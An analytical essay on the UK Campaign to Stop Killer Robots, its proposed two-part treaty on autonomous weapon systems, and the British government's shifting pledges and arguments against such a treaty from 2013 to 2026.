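# The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the British government on a treaty banning autonomous weapons

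## The coalition, the treaty it wants and the law it wants to add to

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of British non-governmental organisations, academics and technology specialists. It wants states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. For most of the time since 2013, British ministers have replied that states do not need one because international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already covers these weapons.

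The campaign and the government both hold that people must control weapons. Tobias Ellwood, then a Foreign Office minister, told campaigners in a letter printed in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) that British weapons would "always be under human control". Campaigners acknowledged "significant overlaps in our objectives" in a letter to the Defence Secretary, UNA-UK's *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021). The two sides disagree about whether this principle needs to be made binding by a treaty, and about how much a person must know and decide before a weapon counts as controlled.

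### Who belongs to it

The coalition is the British arm of Stop Killer Robots, a global campaign. Seven organisations set up the global campaign in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013, according to the campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Human Rights Watch was its first coordinator. The only specifically British group on its nine-member steering committee was Article 36, a small non-profit that works on weapons law and is named after a treaty article explained below. Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012 and says in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) that it was the first non-governmental organisation to do so.

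It also organised the London launch, and described the two days in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*. About sixty campaigners met for a day of workshops. The next day, a talking robot named David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and campaigners briefed MPs and peers. One of the peers, the retired admiral Lord West, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets "quite abhorrent". Eleven organisations, including Amnesty International UK, Drone Wars UK, the Methodist Church and the Quakers, wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron. In the letter, which Article 36 (2013) published, they asked the government to make its position clear, release information on any autonomous weapons under development in Britain, and work for a treaty banning them.

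By August 2020 the British coalition had 15 member organisations, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020). Five of them ran it: Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom – UK, and the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), which also provides the coalition's coordinator. Members do not have to endorse everything that goes out in the coalition's name. The global campaign now has more than 300 member organisations. Its coordinator in April 2023, Richard Moyes, was also managing director of Article 36 and a member of the AI ethics panel at the Ministry of Defence, which the British coalition lobbies.

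### From a ban to a treaty in two parts

In 2013 the founders demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which they wanted states to agree before the weapons came into general use. They defined these as weapons able to select and attack targets without any human intervention. Read literally, this definition covers some weapons that navies already had. On the day of the launch a Ministry of Defence spokesperson, quoted by Stop Killer Robots, brought up Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles while a human operator oversees the engagement. Article 36 regarded weapons that make the final choice of target as a step towards killer robots, which they would become if combined with greater autonomy of movement and operation. The campaigners needed a better definition of what to ban, and took some years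 to produce one.

The campaigners based their proposed ban on "meaningful human control", which requires that people understand and can limit what a weapon will strike, where and for how long. In an April 2015 letter, reproduced in Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015), the British members urged the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, to support this principle for every individual attack. A year later they described the weapons they wanted to outlaw as those that operate without such control. They were still proposing a single prohibition, which Human Rights Watch (2019) presented as the global campaign's preferred option as late as March 2019.

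The two-part design dates from Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (November 2019). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which proposed it jointly with the campaign, describes a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, followed by prohibitions on some weapons that select and engage targets, and positive obligations (duties to act) for all the others. The British coalition put the same proposal to ministers in UNA-UK's *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (September 2020).

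The coalition still used the word "ban" in that submission, and a month earlier Amnesty International UK was still telling students that the aim was to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. But after a parliamentary roundtable in February 2025, the coalition wrote, in an account UNA-UK republished, that the treaty would not be an outright ban and would let states develop these weapons under agreed rules.

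The coalition has softened its demand in only one respect. Under the newer proposal, armies could keep many autonomous weapon systems. But the treaty would cover every weapon whose sensors trigger the use of force, including some in service today, and it would ban weapons that target people even when a human controls them, which the 2016 wording would have allowed.

Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at Article 36, explained how an autonomous weapon works in her *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* to a House of Lords committee in April 2023. The weapon gathers information through its sensors and applies force if it calculates that the information matches a stored "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a tank. The person who launched it therefore does not choose the exact moment, place or object of the strike. Minor considers control meaningful when the user knows what will fit the profile, including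 things nobody means to hit, and when the area and duration of the operation are limited enough for them to apply the law to what might happen.

Moyes went through cases when he appeared before the same committee in June 2023, and the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) is the best guide to where the coalition's lines would fall:

| Weapon | How it works | Where it would fall |
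|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Watches a patch of sky and fires when a radar signature matches its profile | Lawful, because operators control it effectively |
| Loitering munition such as the HAROP | Flies over an area for a long time, looking for a target that fits | On the boundary; the wider the area and the longer the flight, the less its user can predict |
| Weapon that goes on learning its target profiles after launch | Changes what it will attack without a person's approval | Prohibited: no meaningful human control |
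| Sentry gun of the kind on the Korean border | Can detect and fire on people by itself, though in 2023 nobody was using it in that mode | Prohibited if anyone used it in that mode, because it targets people |

Lord Grocott, a Labour peer, pressed Moyes to name an existing piece of equipment that he would outlaw. Moyes said that on the control test he was "not sure that there are any straightforwardly now", so that half of the prohibition was still pre-emptive ten years after the campaign's launch.

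The ban on targeting people is harder to justify to a soldier. If a sentry gun covers a fenced strip of ground where no civilian ever goes, its user knows what it will hit and where, so the argument from control is weak. Moyes granted that one could make a military case for such a gun. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative peer, asked whether he would still ban it if North Korea had an identical one, and Moyes said he thought so. His objection was partly moral, that a machine that processes people for death reduces them to data. He also argued that a sensor cannot tell whether a person is a lawful target, because that depends on context, and even carrying a gun does not automatically make someone targetable. He added that guns of this kind leave civilians responsible for keeping out of the way, and compared them to anti-personnel mines, which most states have given up despite their uses. Someone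 who judges weapons only by the civilians they kill could accept the first prohibition and still object to this one.

### The rules already in force

International humanitarian law has three main rules for anyone planning an attack.

- Distinction: attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. A drone crew may strike a tank but not the school bus behind it.
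- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive beside the military advantage. A commander may not bring down a full block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof.
- Precaution: they must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. A pilot who can bomb a bridge now or in ten minutes waits for the passenger train to cross.

The state has a fourth duty, well before any battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which gave the organisation Article 36 its name, requires a legal review of each new weapon. For instance, before an army buys a munition that homes in on radar, its lawyers ask whether it can tell an air-defence battery from a civilian airport. Britain does these reviews but does not publish them, which the organisation complained about in 2013.

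Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs a founding member of the global campaign, gave the Lords committee an example that shows how these duties fit together. Some loitering munitions are built to attack radars on the assumption that each belongs to an anti-aircraft installation, but a radar might be on a hospital roof. The strike could then be unlawful even though the munition worked as its makers intended. A review in London can establish what sets the weapon off, but not what will be underneath the radar on the day. Somebody has to judge that at the time, and the coalition's case for new law starts from the complaint that the present rules set no numerical limit on how large an area, or how long a period, one such judgement may cover.

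### Geneva and the consensus rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its parties add to it by negotiating protocols. In 1995 they adopted one that banned blinding lasers before armies had started using them, and campaigners have since cited it as a precedent.

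The parties decide by consensus, which means all 128 have to agree, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). In practice, any one of them can block a proposal, even one that most of the others support. Stop Killer Robots estimates that 130 countries support a legally binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Yet at their November 2026 conference the parties agreed a mandate for an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

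Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Britain joined both of those treaties. The coalition was already suggesting this approach in 2020. Minor pointed the Lords committee to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a seat and a majority is enough. States that dislike the resulting treaty could stay out of it, possibly including those with the most advanced weapons.

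### How the coalition lobbies

The campaign's oldest method is writing to ministers. It wrote to Cameron in 2013, Hammond in 2015 and 2016, and Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, in 2018. UNA-UK and Article 36 recruited technology firms such as the Shadow Robot Company for the 2018 letter, to argue that requiring human control would not hold back British AI. Article 36's *Tech companies and civil society urge UK to take action* (2018) contains the text. Such letters seldom change a policy, but they can oblige officials to put it in writing. Ellwood's 2016 reply gave three reasons for opposing a treaty, which campaigners have disputed ever since.

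They also cite public opinion. An Ipsos MORI poll conducted for the global campaign in December 2018, and publicised in Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, found that 54% of British respondents opposed weapons that choose and kill targets with no human intervention. The poll covered only those weapons, so it is poor evidence of support for the two-part treaty.

In summer 2021 the coalition formed a cross-party group of sympathetic parliamentarians. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* lists ten of them, including the former Labour Defence Secretary Lord Browne, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, the Conservative Baroness Hodgson and the Bishop of Oxford. The coalition sends members briefings and invitations, but joining does not commit them to supporting a treaty. Members can ask written questions, which government departments have to answer on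 the record. In August and September 2022 they asked nine about the government's new defence AI strategy.

The coalition's own tally of parliamentary activity for 2021–22, in UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, is over 20 parliamentary questions, 10 oral interventions and 3 events. But when the Bishop of Oxford asked the central question, whether the government would support a legal instrument, the government again said no.

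An amendment to the Armed Forces Bill is an example of this method. On 1 November 2021 Lord Clement-Jones raised autonomous weapons in the Lords. The coalition found the minister's reply vaguer than earlier British statements and prepared an analysis. On 23 November the Lords debated the amendment, proposed by Lord Browne, which would have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for the British armed forces and Britain's part in international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Speakers used the coalition's analysis to criticise the new wording, and several of the champions joined the debate. Lord Browne withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society.

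Lord Browne's amendment created no new legal duty, but it did get a response from a minister, which is often why peers table amendments they expect to withdraw. Ten days later the coalition wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, asking whether a human would always be "in the loop" when British forces decided to use lethal force. Some of the champions met the minister and his officials the following year, before the nine written questions were submitted. This account comes from UNA-UK, which does not claim that the debate led to the meeting.

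In 2022 UNA-UK hoped that the Lords would agree to a one-year inquiry into autonomous weapons, and by spring 2023 a committee was conducting one. Three of the 13 members present when Moyes gave evidence that June (Lord Browne, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Hodgson) were on UNA-UK's list of champions, and the most awkward questions came from other members.

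## What the government has promised not to build

The British pledge comes from a late-night House of Commons debate on 17 June 2013, recorded in Hansard (2013), the official report of Parliament. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had recommended that every state declare a national moratorium on testing, making, acquiring or using what he called lethal autonomous robotics until governments had agreed how to regulate them. The UN Human Rights Council discussed his report in Geneva on 30 May. Nia Griffith, the Labour MP who obtained the Commons debate, said that Britain had been the only state there to oppose a moratorium, and asked why.

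Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied that many states in Geneva had expressed no view and that there was far less support for a moratorium than Griffith suggested. He did not deny that Britain had opposed one. Griffith had sent him her speech that afternoon and he had discussed it with officials, so it is fair to read his words closely, and some of his statements are much stronger than others.

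| Burt's words | What they amount to |
|---|---|
| Britain does "not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" | A statement of fact about June 2013 |
| It has "no intention of developing them" | The government's wish at the time, which it could change |
| Its weapons "will always be under human control" | A promise about the future, worth as much as the meaning of "control" |
| It has "no plans at present to develop lethal autonomous robotics" | An intention with a time limit |
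| It does "not intend to formalise that in a national moratorium" | A refusal to go beyond a statement |
| It must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves" | Freedom to change course, within international law |

Ministers have repeated the "no intention" line ever since, although it is one of the weaker assurances. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had given an even weaker version in the Lords that March, when he said the ministry "currently has no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention" (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). Burt also said that the ministry funded no research into fully autonomous weapons. He added that no planned "offensive" system would be able to attack without a human involved in the decision, which left room for defensive systems that could.

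All of this was government policy, which no court could enforce and a later minister could drop without a vote in Parliament. A moratorium might have been no more binding in law, but a government would have to announce that it was ending one, and it can drop an intention without telling anyone. Griffith pointed to a middle course, a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 that barred such weapons unless they went through set procedures, with approval from specified levels of official. A month later a British minister, citing operational security, turned down a suggestion that the UK consider a code for its own drones that would cover, among other things, acceptable levels of automation.

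The pledge also covered only the government's own actions. When the Liberal Democrat MP Tessa Munt asked what would stop a British company from developing such a weapon for export, Burt cited existing weapons law and export criteria.

He refused a moratorium on the grounds that nobody could predict the technology, and that it would be wrong to deny British troops a legitimate capability that might help them do their job quickly and safely. That is a respectable reason for a defence minister to give, but it is hard to reconcile with his other claim that these weapons could never comply with the law. If they couldn't, a moratorium would not have denied the troops any legitimate capability. Burt later wrote a letter restating the policy. In *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*, Article 36 welcomed the letter's support for international talks, but took it to stress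 that Britain did not intend to rule out developing the technology.

### The ship that fires by itself

Griffith had defined the weapons that worried her as robots that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Burt told her the definition was correct. Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, then raised a naval weapon already in use that worked entirely by itself once its crew had set the parameters, and asked how it differed from a fully autonomous weapon.

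Burt answered that setting the parameters "is the human element". A ship under missile attack does not need an operator to press a button for every shot, because the system fires automatically within limits people have chosen. Lethal autonomous robotics would go a step further, he said, and no one had yet reached that point.

This does not fit the definition he had just accepted. The crew choose the settings before the weapon starts work, but the definition concerns what happens afterwards, when nobody intervenes. Read literally, it makes the ship's missile defence a fully autonomous weapon, so Britain already possessed some. The same is true under the Red Cross definition, which also depends on what happens after activation.

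The coalition does not mean that label as an accusation, since its treaty would allow missile defence to stay in service because people control it well enough. Burt and the campaigners agree about this weapon for much the same reasons.

Somebody sets the parameters of every autonomous weapon, even a munition that an army sends to circle over a whole province for a day and hit any armoured vehicle. The pledge therefore rules out almost nothing unless the parameters have to be tight, in which case somebody has to specify how tight. Griffith had asked what level of human control the government considered sufficient, and Burt said that forces would identify targets "with an appropriate level of command authority and control".

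The ministry's lawyers review each new weapon, and policy at the time required every weapon to be under human control. Article 36 reasoned that the lawyers must therefore have been using some standard for how much control was enough, and it asked the government to publish that standard.

### Definitions, 2011 to 2021

Burt's answer makes more sense in light of the ministry's 2011 military doctrine, which reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent. Such a machine, told to keep a convoy safe, would work out for itself what this required and whom to attack. Nothing in service came close, and a gun that shoots at whatever flies fast towards the ship was merely automatic. By this definition, Burt could truthfully say that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. But a few minutes earlier he had agreed to Griffith's definition, which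 was much less demanding. The government was using the doctrine's definition when it described its own weapons.

The government gives up little by promising not to build something that may be impossible. The ministry nevertheless kept the definition when it revised the doctrine in 2017. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the definition for differing from those used by other states. British diplomats in Geneva could say "autonomous weapon" and mean a machine with something like comprehension, while others at the talks meant a missile with a sensor.

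The 2017 doctrine said more plainly that the ministry had no intention of developing systems that worked without "human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". On 8 November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, told Sky News that Britain might one day have an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 "might be robots". The coalition wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, on 20 November, quoting the doctrine and asking whether policy had changed. Article 36 published the letter. Carter's remark did not strictly contradict the doctrine, since a robot can carry supplies, or a gun that a person fires by remote control. But it suggested that the doctrine would do little to stop an army that wanted robots in large numbers.

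British papers for the Geneva talks described human control as exercised throughout a weapon's life, from design onwards. In the same letter, the campaigners accepted this but feared that attention would focus on research and development. They wanted people to control where and for how long a weapon was used, and against what targets, each time it was used. A joint unit of the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office replied on 4 January 2021, agreeing that human control should be the focus of international discussion.

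In November 2021 a minister gave the Lords the new wording, which campaigners found vaguer. According to UNA-UK, Lord Coaker, speaking for Labour, asked for an unequivocal commitment that there would "always be human oversight when it comes to AI". Burt had volunteered a promise containing the word "always" eight years earlier.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

The fullest British statement came in June 2022, in an annex to the Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry warned that AI might produce weapons that find and attack targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". It called such weapons unacceptable and repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

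The pledge was almost word for word Burt's, but it now covered any weapon with too little human involvement for its context, rather than machines that understand intent. In principle this made the promise wider, because the new description could apply to quite simple machines.

The range of weapons the policy allows depends on who judges the context. The ministry said human involvement could mean real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". It argued that constant supervision could needlessly limit a weapon's performance, and gave the example of a ship that may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. Burt's reply to Flynn had become general policy, which the ministry did not restrict to ships or defence.

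Members of the coalition welcomed part of this in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. They were glad that the government still accepted a limit on what machines should do, and that it now used ethics as well as law to decide where that limit lay. They also welcomed the end of the old "sci-fi-esque" definition, which had directed concern at far-off machines while more ordinary ones neared production. But they complained that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything", and that the military was in effect telling the public to leave the matter to it. The ministry had not required limits on how long or over what area a weapon operates, and had not required its user to understand the target profile. It also did not say whether a machine might automatically fire on people.

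There is a fair case for the vagueness, because a ship at sea and a drone over a town need different kinds of control, and one rule for both would be useless for one of them. The coalition accepts this, and UNA-UK agreed that operating parameters can amount to meaningful control. It disputed where the limits are set and whether anyone outside the Ministry of Defence can see them. The ministry recorded that even its own AI ethics panel, on which Moyes sat, had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

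That autumn, parliamentarians asked how officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable. The defence minister Baroness Goldie replied in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into practice, including "further elaboration" of the concept. She added that serving military lawyers review each weapon and that their findings go into the instructions for using it. These reviews may well limit particular weapons, but they are secret.

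The Bishop of Oxford asked for an assurance that weapons would stay under human supervision at the point of any decision to take a life. He also asked how the government had assessed the particular ethics of machines that target humans. According to UNA-UK, the answers contained neither the assurance nor any sign that officials had made such an assessment. That assurance would have been hard to reconcile with the government's policy, which lets people exercise control in advance.

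### The definition the government would not adopt

In December 2023 the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which had heard from Moyes that summer, told the government to define autonomous weapons. It found that the lack of a working definition made it harder for Britain to form a meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. "Partially" autonomous weapons would do some of this by themselves, to differing degrees. The committee's definition of "fully" autonomous is very close to the one Burt had called correct in 2013.

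In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers said they did not intend to adopt "an official or operative definition" of autonomous weapons for the time being. They expected others to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever it covered, and they thought this a threat to British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also objected that a definition describes what a weapon could do, whatever controls its users apply, so a ban might cover a weapon that its users always prevent from acting alone.

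The second reason has some force, because a sentry gun that can fire by itself is "fully" autonomous under the committee's definition even if soldiers only ever operate it by hand. But defining a class of weapons does not ban it, and the government acknowledged that the committee was not suggesting a ban. Ministers did not mention that if they had accepted the definition, the missile defence on British warships would have counted as fully autonomous, and they would have had to withdraw or rewrite the pledge.

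The reply did contain more about control than the 2022 policy. The UK Government described human involvement as the many points in a weapon's life at which qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit it. These points come before use (testing, training), during it (setting parameters, monitoring) and after it (investigations). An investigation can improve later strikes but comes too late to control the one it examines, so a long list of such points does not prove that anyone controlled a given attack. Ministers also wrote that an engagement at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. This is the nearest they have come to setting a limit on autonomy, and it is roughly where the coalition would start.

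The government's wording has kept changing. A ministry directive from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website.

### What the pledge rules out in 2026

In 2013 Burt described autonomous weapons as "far beyond the present technology". *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) states that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in that war. The following month the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

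In June the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) committed over £5 billion to "autonomous systems" over four years. The ministry wants armed autonomous vehicles and drones for the army, and "autonomous fighter jets" to fly alongside crewed ones. By 2030 it hopes to have the navy's first large autonomous vessels, including a prototype uncrewed missile platform. A separate £100 million will fund a taskforce whose four priorities include swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

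Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) lists £5 billion for drones and over £5 billion for military AI as separate items, but they appear to be the same money, since the Ministry of Defence gives the same figure for "uncrewed" and "autonomous" systems. Some of the money is for unarmed surveillance craft. Still, the ministry now uses "autonomous" freely for machines that would not have met the definition in its 2011 doctrine.

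The government is also spending £1.8 billion on a Digital Targeting Web, a network to link the sensors that find targets, the people and software that assess them, and the weapons that strike them. The army's contribution is Project Asgard, which it took on exercise in Estonia in 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists Asgard among about a dozen British military AI programmes. Others serve the navy, the RAF's future combat aircraft and defence intelligence. Drone Wars UK objects to Asgard because it uses AI to make lethal strikes much faster.

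The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out what the ministry wants from suppliers. One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". The software must identify targets automatically from every available source and present them to its users. Where people and AI share the work, the ministry also requires that humans "remain in the loop", and then adds "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans assist with decisions but do not take them. The ministry probably meant this to describe the AI, because in the accompanying scenario software recommends targets and human operators check them against the rules of engagement.

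POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, likewise describes the network as decision support for human operators, and reports that Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons. A strike that a person approves is consistent with the pledge. It would probably also fall outside the coalition's treaty, because a person rather than a sensor triggers it. But if software has found the target, ranked it and matched it to a weapon, all for the sake of speed, the person may have only seconds to disagree. Burt's promise of human control was about weapons, and he made it before software could do much of the work of choosing targets.

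The ministry has promised new policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI. Until it sets firmer limits, the pledge forbids only a weapon whose use no human has shaped at any stage, and no competent commander would want one. Still, MPs can hold ministers to the pledge, and the ministry's lawyers have a reason to ask about human control when they review a weapon. The uncrewed missile vessel would be a good test. If a crew ashore approves each launch, even the 2013 definition allows it. If the crew chooses only a stretch of sea and a type of ship, and the vessel selects and attacks targets without further approval, it is the weapon that Griffith described and that Burt said Britain had no intention of developing. The ministry could build that version under the 2022 policy, provided its own officials thought the parameters suited the context.

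## The government's arguments against a treaty and the coalition's replies

Ministers have given four reasons for refusing a treaty: existing law is adequate, nobody has agreed what a treaty would ban, a ban would hold back useful technology, and hostile states would not comply. They usually give a reason in a sentence or two of a letter or parliamentary answer, leaving some steps in the argument unstated.

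### Existing law is enough

Alistair Burt gave the boldest version of this argument in June 2013. Nia Griffith had warned that robots might never meet the requirements of international humanitarian law. Hansard has his reply: "She is absolutely correct; they will not." His argument was:

1. States may not develop weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law.
2. Fully autonomous weapons cannot comply with it.
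3. So existing law already prevents states from developing them, and nobody needs a treaty to ban them.

Burt also relied on three unstated assumptions: that other states would interpret the law as he did, that they would review their new weapons properly, and that the machines would remain unable to comply with the law. If a machine could comply, the law would no longer prohibit its use.

The Ministry of Defence had interpreted the law differently from Burt. Two months before the debate, Article 36 quoted the ministry's 2011 doctrine on a drone that searches an area and fires based on its own sensor data, without human approval. The ministry called this "only a small technical step" from existing practice, and "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. It conceded that distinction and proportionality would be especially hard for a machine, but expected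 good enough artificial intelligence in "less than 15 years", or by 2026. The ministry thus saw a temporary technical obstacle, whereas Burt, a Foreign Office minister, saw a permanent one two years later. UNA-UK complains that the government ignores how differently states interpret the law, and interpretations had differed even between these two British departments.

Burt also said that the law would "prevent" the development of these weapons and that it was robust enough to "regulate" their development and use. Article 36 asked him to choose between these claims, since a law that only regulates a weapon lets armies have it.

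Later, the government mostly made the weaker claim. In 2015 the Foreign Office said that humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area", according to The Independent's *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN*. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the government acknowledged that others wanted new rules for situations they thought the law did not cover, but said it believed "there is no gap".

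On 30 June 2025 the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked how the Ministry of Defence had assessed the adequacy of regulations on autonomous weapons. Luke Pollard, the Minister for the Armed Forces, replied that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as Britain looked to use more AI-enabled weapons, according to Westminster Brief. His reply addressed whether Britain would obey the rules rather than whether they were good enough. Pollard did not contradict Burt, because "AI-enabled" is a wider category than Burt's robots. But the law had been Britain's reason for not building those robots in 2013, and by 2025 ministers mentioned it mainly as a condition for using more AI-enabled weapons.

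Major Kathleen McKendrick made a better case for Burt's second premise in 2018, in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She wrote in her own name, but she was a serving British Army officer on a fellowship at the think tank Chatham House, so she was not wholly independent of the government she defended. She argued that a machine has no moral agency, however sophisticated it becomes. Proportionality requires somebody to judge whether civilian harm is excessive, and in her view a machine could not make that judgement even if it got better results than a person. She concluded that humanitarian law "already effectively prohibits" such systems.

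Article 36 has a very similar view of the law. In a 2013 paper, it objected to treating proportionality as a problem for software to solve, because the rules depend on people who could break them and choose not to. But it drew the opposite conclusion about a treaty. If the government thinks the law rules these weapons out, it should support an instrument that makes this explicit, and if it thinks the law allows them, the case for a new prohibition is even stronger. McKendrick's argument shows at most that a ban would repeat existing law. The government could answer that repetition does harm if states treat whatever the new text leaves out as permitted, but that is a reason to draft the text carefully.

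In January 2021 the government told campaigners that new technology could "support compliance" with humanitarian law and so protect civilians. This is consistent with Burt's "they will not" only if the two statements are about different machines. McKendrick distinguished them by saying that well-designed automation can help people follow the law while they keep effective control, but that a machine cannot take over their responsibility. But the definition Burt had accepted also covers the missile defences on British warships, so his claim would make them illegal, which neither side believes. He needed a narrower definition, and control of weapons outside it would then depend on how well the law regulates the weapons it permits.

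The government's case against a treaty depends partly on its weapons reviews, which are secret. Burt promised to put the policy on these reviews in the Commons Library. In 2023 the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems told the government to demonstrate to Parliament that its reviews worked for AI, especially for weapons that continue learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for reviewing those weapons again. British reviews, however good, would not restrain a state that does not review its own weapons.

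Griffith also warned of an "accountability vacuum". A person switches the weapon on, but nobody decides on the particular strike, so it is unclear who answers for it. Ministers agreed in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and said that the chain of command, rules of engagement and existing safety duties already assign it. This works for an officer who launches a weapon carelessly, but less well when everyone has done their job and the weapon hits a school for a reason nobody foresaw, which can also happen with ordinary weapons. The coalition's proposed limits on area and duration would make such surprises rarer, which seems a stronger argument for the limits than the difficulty of finding someone to blame.

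The existing-law argument is weakest on weapons that target people. In its letter to Ben Wallace of 3 December 2021, published by UNA-UK, the coalition asked for a treaty banning systems "capable of targeting humans autonomously", and called this a "clear moral red line". Eight weeks later, the Ministry of Defence restated its opposition to a treaty when it answered a parliamentary question about the Red Cross's similar case for one.

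The Bishop of Oxford raised these weapons again in 2022, in one of three questions numbered HL2031 to HL2033. Baroness Goldie replied that the government knew of ethical concerns about the "potential misuse" of AI, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022). The coalition, however, objects to the intended use. In an analysis published by UNA-UK, it asked whether the government would accept a weapon that picked out people by biometrics, or by their apparent gender, race or age, and said it was not enough to reply that humanitarian law did not yet prohibit this. The coalition wants a new rule. A minister can reasonably think that rule a bad idea, but has to argue against the rule itself rather than defend the existing ones.

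By 2024 the government's case rested on the premise that general rules already cover autonomous weapons. Britain has not always reasoned this way, since it joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties although the rule of distinction already applied to both weapons. States evidently found it useful to decide in advance whether a whole class of weapons could be used, rather than leave commanders to decide for each attack.

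### Nobody has defined what to ban

The Bishop's third question, HL2033, asked whether Britain would support a treaty on the coalition's two-part model. Goldie said no. Without international agreement on definitions, she wrote, a legal instrument "would have to ban undefined systems". The argument is:

1. States have not agreed what an autonomous weapon is.
2. A treaty made without an agreed definition would ban undefined systems.
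3. Such a ban would be difficult to apply and could severely damage legitimate research.
4. So Britain should not support a treaty.

She had pointed to the lack of an agreed definition in the Lords the previous November, when Lord Clement-Jones asked for a mandate to negotiate (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

The first premise was true. McKendrick explained that agreement is hard because people speak of losing "human control" in quite different situations. A machine gun with a heat sensor as its trigger is a misuse of simple automation. An operator with too much information and too little time may be nominally in charge of a system that nobody could control. A drone crew may feel so remote from its decisions that its control is no longer effective. She thought participants in the Geneva talks needed to be more specific about which of these risks they were considering.

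The coalition replied that Goldie had mischaracterised negotiation, because states would use it to "develop clear common understandings and rules". A treaty without a definition would be a bad outcome, but starting talks hardly makes it inevitable, and Britain could refuse to sign such a treaty.

The answer to HL2033 is also odd, because the Bishop had taken his description of the weapons to be prohibited, those without "context-appropriate human involvement", from the ministry's own policy. If the phrase is clear enough for British officers to know what they must not build, it is at least a start on a treaty, and any vagueness that rules it out for a treaty is also a defect in the national policy.

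Britain opposed a treaty in 2022 because there was no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and in 2024 it declined to offer a definition partly because doing so might lead to a treaty. A British definition would not have created international agreement, but having withheld one for that reason, the government cannot blame only others for the lack of agreement.

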